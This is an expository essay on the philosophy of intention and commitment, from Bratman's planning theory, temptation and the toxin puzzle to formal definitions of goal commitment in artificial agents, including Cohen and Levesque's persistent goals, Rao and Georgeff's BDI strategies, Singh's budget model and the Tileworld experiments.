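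KD's four-week break from levodopa suggests a better test. While the drug was working, a patient like him could decide to do something during the break, such as phone a friend on a certain day. On that day, an experimenter would check that his response to reward had faded and that he still remembered the plan. If he made the call without a prompt, his intention would have survived a severe loss of valuation. If he remembered the plan but couldn't be bothered to call, that would suggest his intentions depend on valuation even after he has formed them.

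## What does an intention add, and when should it be dropped?

The valuationist's best explanation of how people keep to a plan relies on states that settle what to do, so that the agent need not compare her options again. Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are such states, and that desires and beliefs cannot play the same role. Most of the debate about when to drop an intention starts from his planning theory.

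### What intentions do that desires and beliefs don't

On Bratman's theory, the commuter's intention to go to the bookshop does three jobs. It requires her to work out how to carry it out, so she has to find out when the shop closes. It rules out conflicting options, so she turns down a colleague's offer of a drink at half past five without weighing it against the novel. It also controls her conduct, so she sets off when the time comes and adjusts her route until she arrives. Thirty years later, *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) still gives plans these roles.

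A desire can be very strong and do none of this. The commuter might want to get the novel more than she wants to do anything else that evening, and still put off deciding until she sees how tired she is. She would then have no need to check the closing time and no reason to refuse the drink.

Someone can want to do something and believe that she will do it without intending to. The commuter expects that going to the shop will make her miss the early bus, and she is glad, because a tiresome neighbour takes it. So she wants to miss the bus and believes she will, but she doesn't intend to. She doesn't look for ways to miss it or turn down plans that would let her catch it, and if it is running late, she doesn't slow down.

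This doesn't refute every reduction. Ferrero's *What good is a diachronic will?* (2008) describes David Velleman's view that an intention is a belief about what one will do, which people are motivated to make true because they want to understand themselves. But Ferrero thinks this explains only how people choose between things they were already inclined to do.

Ferrero argues that deciding in advance makes new kinds of activity possible. A bacterium that always moves towards more sugar may reach the source without aiming at it, and if it stops halfway, it has still made half the journey. But a mason who stops before placing the keystone of an arch may be left with a heap of stones. The mason has to place each stone where the whole arch requires it, and must be able to count on still finding the arch worth building tomorrow. This is a good argument that such activities take more than responding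 to immediate surroundings. It is a weaker argument that a valuationist agent with foresight needs to decide in advance, since that agent could recalculate the value of the whole arch before laying each stone.

### The norms of intention

An agent's intentions can only do these jobs if they fit together. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, discusses three norms:

- *Consistency*: she must be able to carry out all her intentions together, given what she believes.
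- *Means-end coherence*: if she intends an end and believes that she can't achieve it without now settling on a certain means, she must settle on that means or give up the end.
- *Stability*: she should not abandon or reopen an intention without good reason.

These norms govern how intentions fit together, whether or not the intentions are good. A burglar who intends to get in through an upstairs window and knows he needs a ladder is incoherent if he doesn't plan to get one, but that doesn't give him a good reason to get it. According to *Are Intentions Reasons* (Broome, 2001), intending an end requires a person to intend the necessary means, but gives her no reason for the means if the end is not worth pursuing. Otherwise she could create a reason for doing something just by deciding to do it, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*.

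Niko Kolodny and other sceptics ask why anyone should care about this sort of fit, which Kolodny suspects is only "psychic tidiness". The question is hardest to answer for stability, because keeping an old intention can mean doing something that now seems worse.

### Why an intention can seem either idle or irrational

If the commuter's reasons still favour the bookshop at half past five, she would go there even if she had never formed the intention, so the intention seems to add nothing. If her reasons now favour going home, keeping the intention seems irrational. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a similar puzzle about someone who has resolved to resist a temptation, in which the choice that looks rational given his beliefs and desires looks irrational given his resolution.

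This dilemma leaves out cases in which reasons favour neither option. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His reasons for staying and for going have no common measure, so neither option is better, nor are they equally good. He might keep changing his mind until it is too late to do either, which Bratman calls *shuffling*. An intention that stopped the shuffling would not be idle, and keeping that intention would not be irrational. A valuationist who believes in a single scale of value would deny that the student's options are incomparable, but would still have to accept that options can tie.

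The dilemma also depends on the commuter knowing which option her reasons favour, but often she could find out only by thinking the matter through again.

### Refusing to ask again

Bratman's early answer builds on his point that thinking takes people time. Suppose reconsidering a plan takes the commuter effort worth 1 unit, and one time in twenty she would find a plan worth 10 units more. Reconsidering would gain her 0.5 units on average, which is less than the effort is worth, so she is better off with a habit of not reconsidering. She will sometimes carry out a plan she could have improved, but Bratman still counts her as rational because it was reasonable for her to have the habit.

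The habit must have exceptions. According to *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019), Bratman thinks people should reconsider when the world differs in a relevant way from what they expected. He also thinks they should reconsider occasionally when the stakes are high, if they can think calmly and without much time or effort.

This works only until she reconsiders. Once she has noticed a better plan, she has already made the effort, and the habit's usefulness is no reason to ignore what she found. J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to following moral rules when breaking them would do more good, a practice he called rule worship. Bratman later accepted that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why someone should follow its norms in a particular case.

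Temptation creates a different problem, because the person may have plenty of time to think and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party. By nine o'clock, she may sincerely believe that a second glass is a good idea. Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that people make resolutions to deal with such temptations. Most intentions don't have this purpose. As *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out, it would be silly to call a plan to make pizza rather than pasta a resolution.

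On Holton's account, a woman who resolves to stop at one glass intends both to stop there and not to let temptation change that intention. She can reasonably refuse to let the inclination she resolved to resist make her reconsider. If she had asked herself at nine o'clock whether to have a second glass, she would have judged it best to have one. But she doesn't ask, so she never makes that judgement and doesn't act against it.

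*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the intention not to give in is just as open to temptation as the intention to stop at one glass. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace that second intention with a desire, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Holton could perhaps reply that a trained habit protects the resolution, and that the woman doesn't weigh this habit against the wine. But as Bratman points out, people at parties often reconsider and still stop at one glass. A rule against reconsidering can't explain why that is rational.

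### Changing one's mind for no reason

John Broome asks much less of a rational agent. Altner (2021) quotes his requirement, Persistence of Intention, in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*. If someone intends to do something, and no *cancelling event* happens in the meantime, rationality requires that she later either still intends to do it or is reconsidering whether to. There are three cancelling events: she reconsiders, comes to believe she has done it, or comes to believe it is impossible.

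The requirement forbids letting an intention lapse. A commuter who forgets the bookshop violates it, and so does Junker's nurse if her intention to nurse children fades without her reconsidering it. This seems harsh, since neither woman did anything wrong that she could have noticed at the time. Yet the requirement is very lenient about deliberate changes of mind. In his 2001 paper, Broome holds that a person may repudiate an intention for no reason.

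Altner objects that Sartre's student could satisfy Broome's requirement and still switch between his two options until he had lost both, because he reconsiders before each switch. Broome might reply that the student should realise that constant reconsideration does more harm than good, and decide to stop. But if he decides never to reconsider, he won't do so even when he learns that his mother has become seriously ill.

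Altner therefore adds a test. The student should reconsider only if something seems to be a problem for his plan and would have changed his view of what he ought to do if he had expected it when he decided. His mother's illness might well pass this test, but a pang of regret that he foresaw would not. The woman at the party foresaw that she would want a second glass, so wanting it now is no reason to reconsider. An unexpected chance to drink a rare Bordeaux is harder to classify.

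### Governing oneself over time

Bratman later answered that people have reason to keep to their plans because they want to govern their own lives. Someone governs herself at a given moment if her choice follows from a coherent set of concerns and plans. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each stage, and her plans must also connect the stages. Ulysses, tied to the mast, has managed his future behaviour, but he isn't governing himself while the sirens sing. The shuffling student governs himself each day but not over the week.

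Bratman compares a person carrying out a plan over time to people acting together. When people share an intention, each intends that they succeed partly through the intentions of the others, with plans that mesh. Similarly, a woman preparing for an interview may decide how to answer certain questions. She intends her later self to follow this plan, and during the interview she adopts it as her own and fills in the details. Her later self cannot influence her earlier self, so a closer comparison is with generations of builders working on the same cathedral.

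This does not yet explain how someone can govern herself when she is tempted. If the woman at the party keeps her resolution, she acts against her present judgement, but if she drops it, she breaks the connection with her earlier plan. Bratman's solution is to add another end, that of governing herself over time. If she cares about this enough, she will on balance favour stopping at one glass, even after reconsidering. Bratman wants this end to be more than a liking for steadfastness, which would again be a concern for mental tidiness, and he accepts that other ends can outweigh it.

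A valuationist could accept most of this, because the end of governing herself works much like the penalty for breaking a plan in the example of the postponed task. Someone who cared little about governing herself would have little reason of this kind to keep her resolution. The extra end also may not settle the student's choice. Bratman acknowledges that when two options have no common measure, they may remain incomparable even after a consideration is added in favour of one. He can say only that shuffling would be a failure of self-government.

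### A reward for intending

Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* tests whether an intention can be worth having even though the action is not worth doing. Hinchman (2016) retells it in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. A reliable device detects your intention, and the money will be in your account when the bank opens. You don't have to drink the toxin, but you may not use tricks, such as a side bet or a machine that would make you drink it.

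You know at midnight that by noon you will have been paid and will have no reason to drink the toxin, so Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention to drink it. If he is right, you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you, and must also expect that acting on it will make sense.

This case is a problem for David Gauthier's theory. According to Altner, Gauthier thinks an agent should keep to a plan if she can expect to end up better off than if she had never adopted it. A million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither, so on this view she should drink the toxin even though she has already been paid.

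Broome's requirement lets her reconsider at ten in the morning and drop the intention. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why she had trouble forming the intention at midnight.

Holton agrees that nobody could form the intention in a single case like Kavka's. But he imagines a world in which a perverse god gives the necessities of life to people who intend to undergo pointless suffering afterwards. He thinks people in that world could rationally train themselves not to reconsider, and so could form such intentions. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, replies that someone who drank the toxin would still feel like an idiot, since she could see that she had already been paid and had nothing to gain.

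Bratman distinguishes the toxin case from the wine case by what a person expects to regret. The woman at the party expects to regret drinking a second glass but not refusing it. Someone who has taken the billionaire's money expects to regret drinking the toxin but not leaving it. Bratman thinks people's plans extend past the action to a later time, *plan's end*, when they look back on it. A person's aim of governing herself supports keeping the resolution about wine, because her earlier and later selves would both approve, but it does not support drinking the toxin.

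Hinchman agrees that regret matters but thinks Bratman has the wrong kind in mind. Suppose a woman is about to join a cult that she knows will make her hate her parents. She decides to spend a loving week with them first. She expects to regret that week for the rest of her life, yet she has no trouble forming the intention. Hinchman therefore takes plan's end to be a point of view that belongs to the plan, not necessarily a time in her actual future. She must not foresee *trust-regret* from that point of view, that is, regret at having trusted her intention. Someone could be delighted with the million dollars and still look back on drinking the toxin and wonder what they were thinking.

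He compares forming an intention to telling a story in which the self who will act is a character and a still later self is the audience. To form the intention, a person must expect that audience to find the story believable. On this view, an earlier decision can guide her without her deliberating again because she can be caught up in the story. If she reopens the question and changes her mind, her earlier decision loses its authority.

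But she would presumably regret drinking the toxin because it was pointless. If so, its pointlessness may explain both the regret and the difficulty of forming the intention. Regret could be a good sign that an intention doesn't deserve trust without being the reason it doesn't.

### Is constancy a requirement at all?

The philosopher Sarah Paul argues that there may be no general requirement to stick to one's intentions. She accepts Bratman's case that many people often have a default reason to do so, but she thinks he has not shown that every planning agent always has one.

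A trivial example makes her view plausible. A man decides to have soup for lunch, but on the way to the counter he picks up a sandwich instead, for no particular reason. Nobody was relying on his decision and changing it took no time, so it is hard to say what he has done wrong.

Another reason for constancy, Paul suggests, is that people need to maintain their ability to commit themselves. Someone who dropped most of her decisions would have little reason to expect the next one to last, so she could hardly make plans that depended on it. But dropping a single decision about a sandwich does no such damage, so this reason doesn't apply in every case either. Paul tentatively concludes that people have many good reasons to keep their intentions, but that rationality doesn't require them to.

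Even if Paul is right, an agent may still need intentions to pursue some ends. Paul's argument challenges the claim that rationality requires stable intentions, but not the usefulness of being able to keep intentions stable. An agent could need that ability to finish a long project even if abandoning the project would not be irrational.

### When a project is going badly

Suppose the finished wardrobe is worth 10 units to the person assembling it. Halfway through, after 4 units of effort, she discovers that the remaining panels don't fit and that making them fit would take 12 more. Finishing is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, so she should stop. The first 4 units are a *sunk cost*, which she can't recover whether she finishes or not. If she counts them in favour of continuing because she doesn't want to waste them, she gets 10 + 4 − 12 = 2 and wrongly carries on.

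Bratman discusses Thomas Kelly's suggestion that it can be sensible to want one's past efforts not to have been in vain. If the wardrobe's builder wants this, finishing is worth more to her than the wardrobe alone. But Bratman doubts that this wish could explain willpower in general. The woman who decided in the morning to drink one glass may have made no effort since then that a second glass would waste.

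None of the accounts of stability requires the builder to continue merely because of what she has spent. On Bratman's early view, the panels are a problem for her plan and she should reconsider. On his later view, ignoring a conclusive reason to change would be stubborn. He gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law while keeping the larger plan of earning a degree. The builder can likewise give up the wardrobe and still plan to have somewhere to keep her clothes. Hinchman would ask whether she could look back on finishing the wardrobe without regretting that she had trusted her intention. Broome's requirement permits her to reconsider but doesn't oblige her to.

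Holton's rule is harder to apply. It protects her resolution from temptation, but should still let her reconsider when she discovers a good reason to. When her arms are tired, the thought "these panels will never fit" could be a discovery or a temptation to quit.

The example is also artificially simple because the builder knows what finishing will cost. In most long projects, people have to estimate their chances of success, and each setback is evidence about those chances. Morton and Paul describe a doctoral student who gets a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on, becomes depressed and misses deadlines. She may want the doctorate as much as ever but have lost confidence that more effort will be enough.

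Suppose the doctorate is worth 10 to her and law school, where she is sure to succeed, is worth 6. She should continue only if her chance of finishing is above 60 per cent. If she starts at 70 per cent and a few setbacks reduce her estimate to 50, she should leave. Morton and Paul point out that someone who always switched as soon as an alternative looked better would complete few difficult projects, because nearly all such projects go through periods when success looks unlikely.

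Refusing to reconsider would keep her from quitting too soon, but it would also keep her from finding out that she should quit or work differently. Berislav Marušić suggests that if an action is up to her and she has sincerely resolved to do it, she should believe that she will do it, whatever the statistics. Morton and Paul reply that she doesn't know whether finishing the doctorate is up to her.

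They propose instead that commitment should raise her *evidential threshold*, the strength of evidence she needs before she changes her mind about her chances. Their argument depends on the controversial claim that the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable conclusion. Suppose that after her setbacks, any estimate of her chances between 45 and 65 per cent is reasonable. An impartial observer may settle on 50, while the student may stay at 65 and continue, because a policy of changing her mind slowly helps her to finish difficult projects. If further failures lower the range to 20–35 per cent, no reasonable estimate would justify continuing.

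Her commitment therefore makes a difference, since an observer with the same evidence and values would leave. It affects how she assesses the evidence, without making her irrational or adding to the value of the doctorate. But it can rationally influence her estimate only within the range that the evidence supports. If evidence always supported exactly one estimate, as some philosophers believe, her commitment could not rationally influence hers at all.

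*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that it is unclear how an agent's deliberation before she commits fits with her deliberation afterwards. Someone deciding whether to enroll may judge her chances by one standard, knowing she will use a more forgiving one once she has started. She might reasonably wonder which standard to trust.

The more forgiving standard also isn't right for everyone. Morton and Paul suggest that people in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better if they respond quickly to bad news. They may not be able to risk another two years of trying.

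### Steadfast or rigid

On all these accounts, an agent can drop an intention too easily. Broome's requirement sets no limit on how long she may keep one. The other accounts do, but they draw the line between steadfastness and rigidity in different places.

| View | Steadfast | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman's early view | She follows habits of not reconsidering that serve her well in general | She ignores a clear problem for the plan |
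| Holton | She won't reconsider because of a temptation she resolved to resist | She also won't reconsider when her circumstances have changed |
| Broome | She keeps the intention until she has done it, thinks it impossible or reconsiders | No line: she may refuse to reconsider for as long as she likes |
| Bratman's later view | Her concerns, including her wish to govern herself, support the plan | She continues despite a conclusive reason to change |
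| Hinchman | She can expect not to regret having trusted her intention | She could already see that she would regret it |
| Paul | She has a reason to be constant in this case | She treats constancy as a duty even when nothing depends on it |
| Morton and Paul | She needs stronger evidence than an observer would before she gives up hope | She hopes for more than any reasonable reading of the evidence allows |

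Several of these distinctions are hard to apply without remembering why one formed the intention. At nine o'clock, "one more glass won't hurt" can feel like a new insight. The woman can recognise it as the temptation she foresaw only if she remembers foreseeing it or has written it down. If she remembered only the instruction to stop at one glass, she could still obey it, but she couldn't tell whether the reason for it still held. She might have decided to stop at one because she was driving home, and a friend might since have offered her a lift.

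## How has commitment to a goal been defined for artificial agents?

The designer of a machine has to write down in advance when it should give up a goal, whereas a person can judge for herself whether a setback is serious enough to make her reconsider. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) took up Bratman's idea that intentions resist reconsideration and tried to state exactly, in formal logic, when an agent may drop one. They presented their account as a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action.

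Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a house. If the bridge on its usual route was closed, a sensible robot would take a longer route. It would stop once it had delivered the parcel, or if the parcel fell into the river and was lost, or if the customer cancelled the order.

### A goal that the robot may not drop too soon

Cohen and Levesque's basic notion is the *persistent goal*. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent $x$ has the persistent goal $p$ under these conditions:

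$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{PGOAL}(x,p)\equiv\ &\mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg p)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{CHOOSE}(x,\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\ \wedge\\ &\mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(x,p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\mathrm{CHOOSE}(x,\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

Here $p$ is "the parcel is at the house". The robot believes that $p$ is false now and has chosen for it to be true later. It will not give up this choice before it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true ($\Box\neg p$).

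$\mathrm{BEL}$ and $\mathrm{CHOOSE}$ are defined in terms of possible worlds, which are complete courses of events. The robot believes something if it is true in every world the robot considers possible, and chooses something if it is true in every world the robot is aiming for. The robot can aim only for worlds it considers possible.

This restriction explains why the robot stops. Once it believes the parcel has arrived, it rules out every course of events in which the parcel has yet to arrive, so it has nothing left to aim for. The same happens if it believes the parcel is at the bottom of the river. When the bridge is closed, it still thinks delivery is possible and has to keep the goal. But it also has to keep the goal when the customer cancels, because the parcel hasn't arrived and still could.

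Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical. They also defined a *relativised* persistent goal, which depends on a further condition $q$, such as "the customer wants the parcel". The last line of the definition then becomes:

$$\mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(x,p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \neg\mathrm{CHOOSE}(x,\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

The definition now allows the robot to give up when it learns of the cancellation, but doesn't require it to. The robot can still consider a later delivery possible and aim for it. The definition also doesn't specify $q$. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, give the example of someone who adopts a goal to serve a larger one and may abandon it once she has achieved the larger one. The designer has to specify such a reason for each goal.

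### From a persistent goal to an intention

A persistent goal that the parcel be at the house doesn't require the robot to take it there. If a neighbour delivers the parcel, the goal is complete. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined an intention as a persistent goal about the agent's own action:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(x,a)\equiv\mathrm{PGOAL}\big(x,\ \mathrm{DONE}(x,\ \mathrm{BEL}(x,\mathrm{HAPPENS}\,a)?\,;\,a)\big)$$

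The robot intends action $a$ if it has the persistent goal of having done $a$ immediately after believing that it was about to do $a$. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the robot's brakes fail and it rolls through the customer's gate, it hasn't carried out an intention to go through the gate.

The definition for outcomes is similar. The robot intends that the parcel be at the house if it has the persistent goal of having done something to bring this about, after believing that it would do something of the kind. Oddly, if the neighbour takes the parcel there first, the robot still hasn't achieved its goal, because it didn't bring the outcome about itself.

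The formula is easy to satisfy, though, because it requires only that the robot do something and that the parcel be at the house afterwards. Even blowing its horn would count if the parcel were then at the house. Herzig and Lorini make the same objection with the example of a person who intends that it be sunny, has breakfast just before sunrise, and so counts as having carried out the intention. They also report the opposite objection, that the definition is too strong, because an agent may intend an outcome and ask somebody else to bring it about.

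Under their own definition, an agent intends an outcome if it has that outcome as a goal and believes that nobody and nothing else will bring it about. A robot that learns that the neighbour is taking the parcel would therefore no longer intend to deliver it, which seems right.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat belief, desire and intention (BDI) as basic attitudes, instead of constructing intention from the other two. Their possible worlds are trees whose branches represent the agent's options. An outcome is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them.

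Besides defining intention, they describe three strategies for keeping one. Suppose an agent intends that $p$ will inevitably come about, and write $\mathrm{E}\Diamond p$ for "it is optional that $p$ will come about":

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps the intention until $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$, when it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent keeps it until $\mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{E}\Diamond p)$, so it also stops if it no longer believes that success is possible.
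- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until $\mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{E}\Diamond p)$, so it also stops if it no longer has the goal.

If the robot notices each event, the definitions have these consequences:

| | Parcel delivered | Bridge closed | Parcel lost | Order cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | Must stop | Must persist | Must stop | Must persist |
| Relativised goal | Must stop | Must persist | Must stop | May stop |
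| Blind | May stop | Must persist | Must persist | Must persist |
| Single-minded | May stop | Must persist | Must stop | Must persist |
| Open-minded | May stop | Must persist | Must stop | Must stop if it gives up the goal |

"May stop" appears under success because Rao and Georgeff's agents can keep an intention for a while after achieving it. A separate axiom requires them to drop every intention eventually.

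Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, since it must drop the intention at some point and can't do so until it believes this. Their other axioms imply that an agent believes that whatever it intends is still possible. A blindly committed robot whose parcel is in the river would therefore have to keep believing it could deliver the parcel, and eventually believe it had delivered it.

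Rao and Georgeff match fanatical commitment with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and relativised commitment with an open-minded one. The match is not exact when the robot is unsure, as it may be at the closed bridge if it doesn't know whether there is another road. It doesn't believe that delivery is impossible, so it has to keep a persistent goal. But it doesn't believe that delivery is possible either, so a single-minded robot would give up.

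Rao and Georgeff's logic handles side effects better than Cohen and Levesque's. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt without intending the pain. Cohen and Levesque can avoid attributing that intention to her only if she might at some point stop believing the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff allow her goals to include worlds she doesn't believe possible, including painless ones, so the pain needn't be among her goals however certain she is of it.

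### What to do at the closed bridge

Under all five definitions, the robot keeps its goal of delivering the parcel when the bridge is closed, but it also needs to give up its plan to cross. An agent can be committed to a means as well as an end. If the robot has a persistent goal of crossing the bridge, and the bridge will reopen tomorrow, crossing is still possible, so the robot has to wait. Making the crossing goal relative to the delivery doesn't help, because the robot still wants to deliver the parcel.

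Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent might be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a robot would abandon the delivery when it no longer had the goal, but would keep its plan to use the bridge as long as it thought it could cross.

Designers of agent programming languages faced this problem in practice. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds only bottles of water. An agent written in the language AgentSpeak might drop the whole goal of quenching its thirst as soon as it couldn't take the next step. One in another language, CANPLAN, might wait indefinitely for more soda.

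In Sardina and Padgham's revised language, the agent has several alternative plans for a goal. If its current plan is blocked and another can proceed, it switches. If none can proceed, it keeps the current plan and waits, since dropping it would gain nothing. The programmer also gives each goal a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal when either becomes true, even by chance. If a plan runs to the end without achieving the goal, the agent tries again.

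A robot with these rules could respond sensibly to all four events. It would take the longer route, and it would stop for a cancellation if the programmer had included "the order is cancelled" in the failure condition. But it could not work out that an unforeseen event had made the delivery pointless.

### Too rigid or empty

*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) argues that this kind of rigidity is hard to remove from Cohen and Levesque's definition. In one example, Joe intends to go to Mars but realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Going to Mars is still possible, so he couldn't drop it if it were a persistent goal. He may not be able to drop it under the relativised version either, because if he wanted to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel, he may still want that as much as ever.

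Singh argues against an obvious repair, which is to let an agent drop a goal when pursuing it takes too many resources. Commitment would then mean intending something for as long as it is worth intending, and this makes the definition empty because it is true of any rational agent. An agent that followed the rule would also have to work out what was best at every moment, so it would have no use for intentions. Valuationists describe agents this way, but Singh thinks agents with limited time need something else.

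Singh instead treats commitment as a budget of effort. When an agent deliberates and adopts an intention, it sets its level of commitment, $c$, equal to the benefit it expects. Each action it takes for that intention subtracts the effort required, $u$, from the budget, leaving $c-u$. When every available action requires more effort than the agent has left, it has to deliberate again.

Suppose the robot expects a benefit of 10 from the delivery, and driving to the bridge costs 4, leaving 6. If the detour costs 5, the robot sets off at once. If the detour costs 7, it reconsiders first, and may well decide to continue, since spending 7 for a benefit of 10 is still worthwhile. The 4 units already spent prompt the robot to reconsider but don't count as a reason to quit, so the rule avoids the sunk cost fallacy.

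The budget limits how long the robot can waste effort on a bad plan, a limit that a persistent goal doesn't set. However, Singh's rules don't require the robot to deliberate when its goal loses value. If the customer cancels, the robot may keep working under the budget it set when the customer still wanted the parcel.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

All these rules depend on what the robot believes, which depends on how often it checks for changes. If it never checks while following its route, it won't learn that the order has been cancelled. But checking takes time, and how often the robot should check may depend on its surroundings.

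Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated robot and an unpredictable environment to study such questions in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). The robot pushed tiles into holes on a grid. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Holes appeared at random, and the agent earned points by reaching one before it disappeared.

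The agent chose a hole, planned a route and started moving. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before planning again. A *cautious* agent made a new plan after every step, and other agents replanned at intervals between these two extremes. Kinny and Georgeff measured *effectiveness* as the points an agent earned divided by the total available from all the holes that appeared, which let them compare trials with different numbers of holes. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took.

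A small calculation shows why both mattered. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and reaches the hole after 2 + 10 = 12 units of time. The cautious agent plans before each step and needs 10 × (2 + 1) = 30, by which time the hole may have gone. But if the hole disappears after the bold agent has taken three steps, it still walks the remaining seven.

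Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent too much time remaking plans they already had. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, since plans soon went out of date and new opportunities kept appearing. The advantage also shifted from cautious to bold agents as planning took longer.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans unless particular events occurred. A bold agent did better if it replanned when its target hole disappeared, and better still if it also replanned when a nearer hole appeared. This supports the idea behind Cohen and Levesque's definition, that an agent should normally keep its goal but drop it in certain circumstances. It also supports Singh's complaint that success and impossibility are not the only reasons to drop a goal, since the agent could benefit from switching to a nearer hole even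 when it could still reach the old one.

The Tileworld is a weak test of commitment, because an agent that abandons one hole loses only the time it spent and can earn just as much from another. Ferrero's mason, who has built half an arch, would lose much more by switching. The Tileworld experiments are therefore better evidence about how often an agent should reconsider than about whether it can finish a long project.

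### Keeping a goal without doing anything

A robot could have the persistent goal of delivering the parcel while sitting in its garage. Cohen and Levesque nevertheless proved that an agent's persistent goals come true under certain conditions. Creel (2005), in a thesis also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, explains that they assumed agents don't persist forever, so the robot must drop its goal at some point. By definition, it can do this only after it believes that the parcel has arrived or never will. If it never believes that the parcel will never arrive, it must at some point believe that the parcel has arrived. And if its beliefs about this are always true, the parcel has arrived.

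Singh pointed out in 1992 that no step in this proof requires the robot to act. The logic excludes a robot that sits in its garage forever, never gives up hope and has true beliefs about the parcel, although such a robot seems possible. Rao and Georgeff concede that their own first theorems have the same weakness, since they hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

They therefore prove another theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and doesn't forget what it believed about the results of those actions. Such an agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded. They also adopt an axiom that an agent does any basic action it intends to do now. But the axiom doesn't explain how an intention to deliver a parcel this afternoon leads to an intention to start the motor.

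Singh's budget theory requires an agent with an intention to act on it eventually, unless it deliberates again first. Creel and colleagues add a similar assumption to Cohen and Levesque's theory. If an agent has a persistent goal and doesn't come to believe it impossible, it must eventually form an intention in a strong sense, which includes believing that it is about to do something that will achieve the goal. This excludes the idle robot only by stipulation, and a designer would still have to build a robot that starts in time.

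Creel and colleagues discuss two more of Singh's objections. One is that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true, so a robot that has just knocked on a door can't have the goal of having just knocked. Creel and colleagues solve this by including an expected result in every intention to act. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice expects the second swing to make a deeper cut, and the robot might knock again to reach someone who has since come downstairs. They conclude that agents should intend actions for their results rather than for their own sake.

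The other objection concerns a robot with two parcels that doesn't know in advance which it will deliver first. The original definition requires it to know the whole sequence of actions before it starts, so if it works out the order as it goes, it may deliver both parcels without having carried out either intention. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which doesn't require a complete plan, from a strong one, which the robot has when it believes it is carrying out such a plan.

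Cohen and Levesque wrote persistence into the definition of a persistent goal. Herzig and Lorini instead derive it from how an agent's choices change after an event. If the event is compatible with what the agent has chosen, the agent either believes it has achieved its goal or still has it. Only an event that its choices had ruled out can make it revise its goals. Their account doesn't need the unspecified condition $q$, but the agent still needs a way to decide how to revise its goals after such an event.

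### Intentions as a database

A robot with several errands also has to decide when to do each one. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of an imaginary household robot. The first drops every task as soon as someone gives it another, so it never brings its owner his beer. The second finishes its tasks but starts them as late as possible. It sets off for the shop just before closing time, finds a bridge open to let boats through, and comes home with nothing for dinner. The third makes a schedule but can't change it. It agrees to start a three-hour house cleaning at noon and misses its two o'clock shopping trip.

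These robots fail because of timing, so a definition that requires only that a goal come true "later" helps little. In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating the problem as database management. A planner decides what to do, while the database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent as new ones arrive.

Van Zee and colleagues define an intention as a pair $(a,t)$, an action and the time for doing it. Intending an action affects what the agent believes. If an agent named Bobby intends to buy food at two, it believes that it will then have food, and it can plan to cook at six. They call Bobby's belief that it will have food a *weak belief*, because it depends on an intention, and Bobby has to give up the belief if it drops the shopping trip. *Strong beliefs*, such as Bobby's belief about how much money it has, don't depend on its intentions.

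The requirements for an action's preconditions are looser than those for its effects. Bobby may intend to buy food without believing that it has enough money, as long as it doesn't believe that it lacks the money, so it can plan on assumptions it hasn't checked. The database is coherent if Bobby considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions together. Checking each action separately would not be enough, because Bobby might have enough money for either food or cleaning equipment but not for both.

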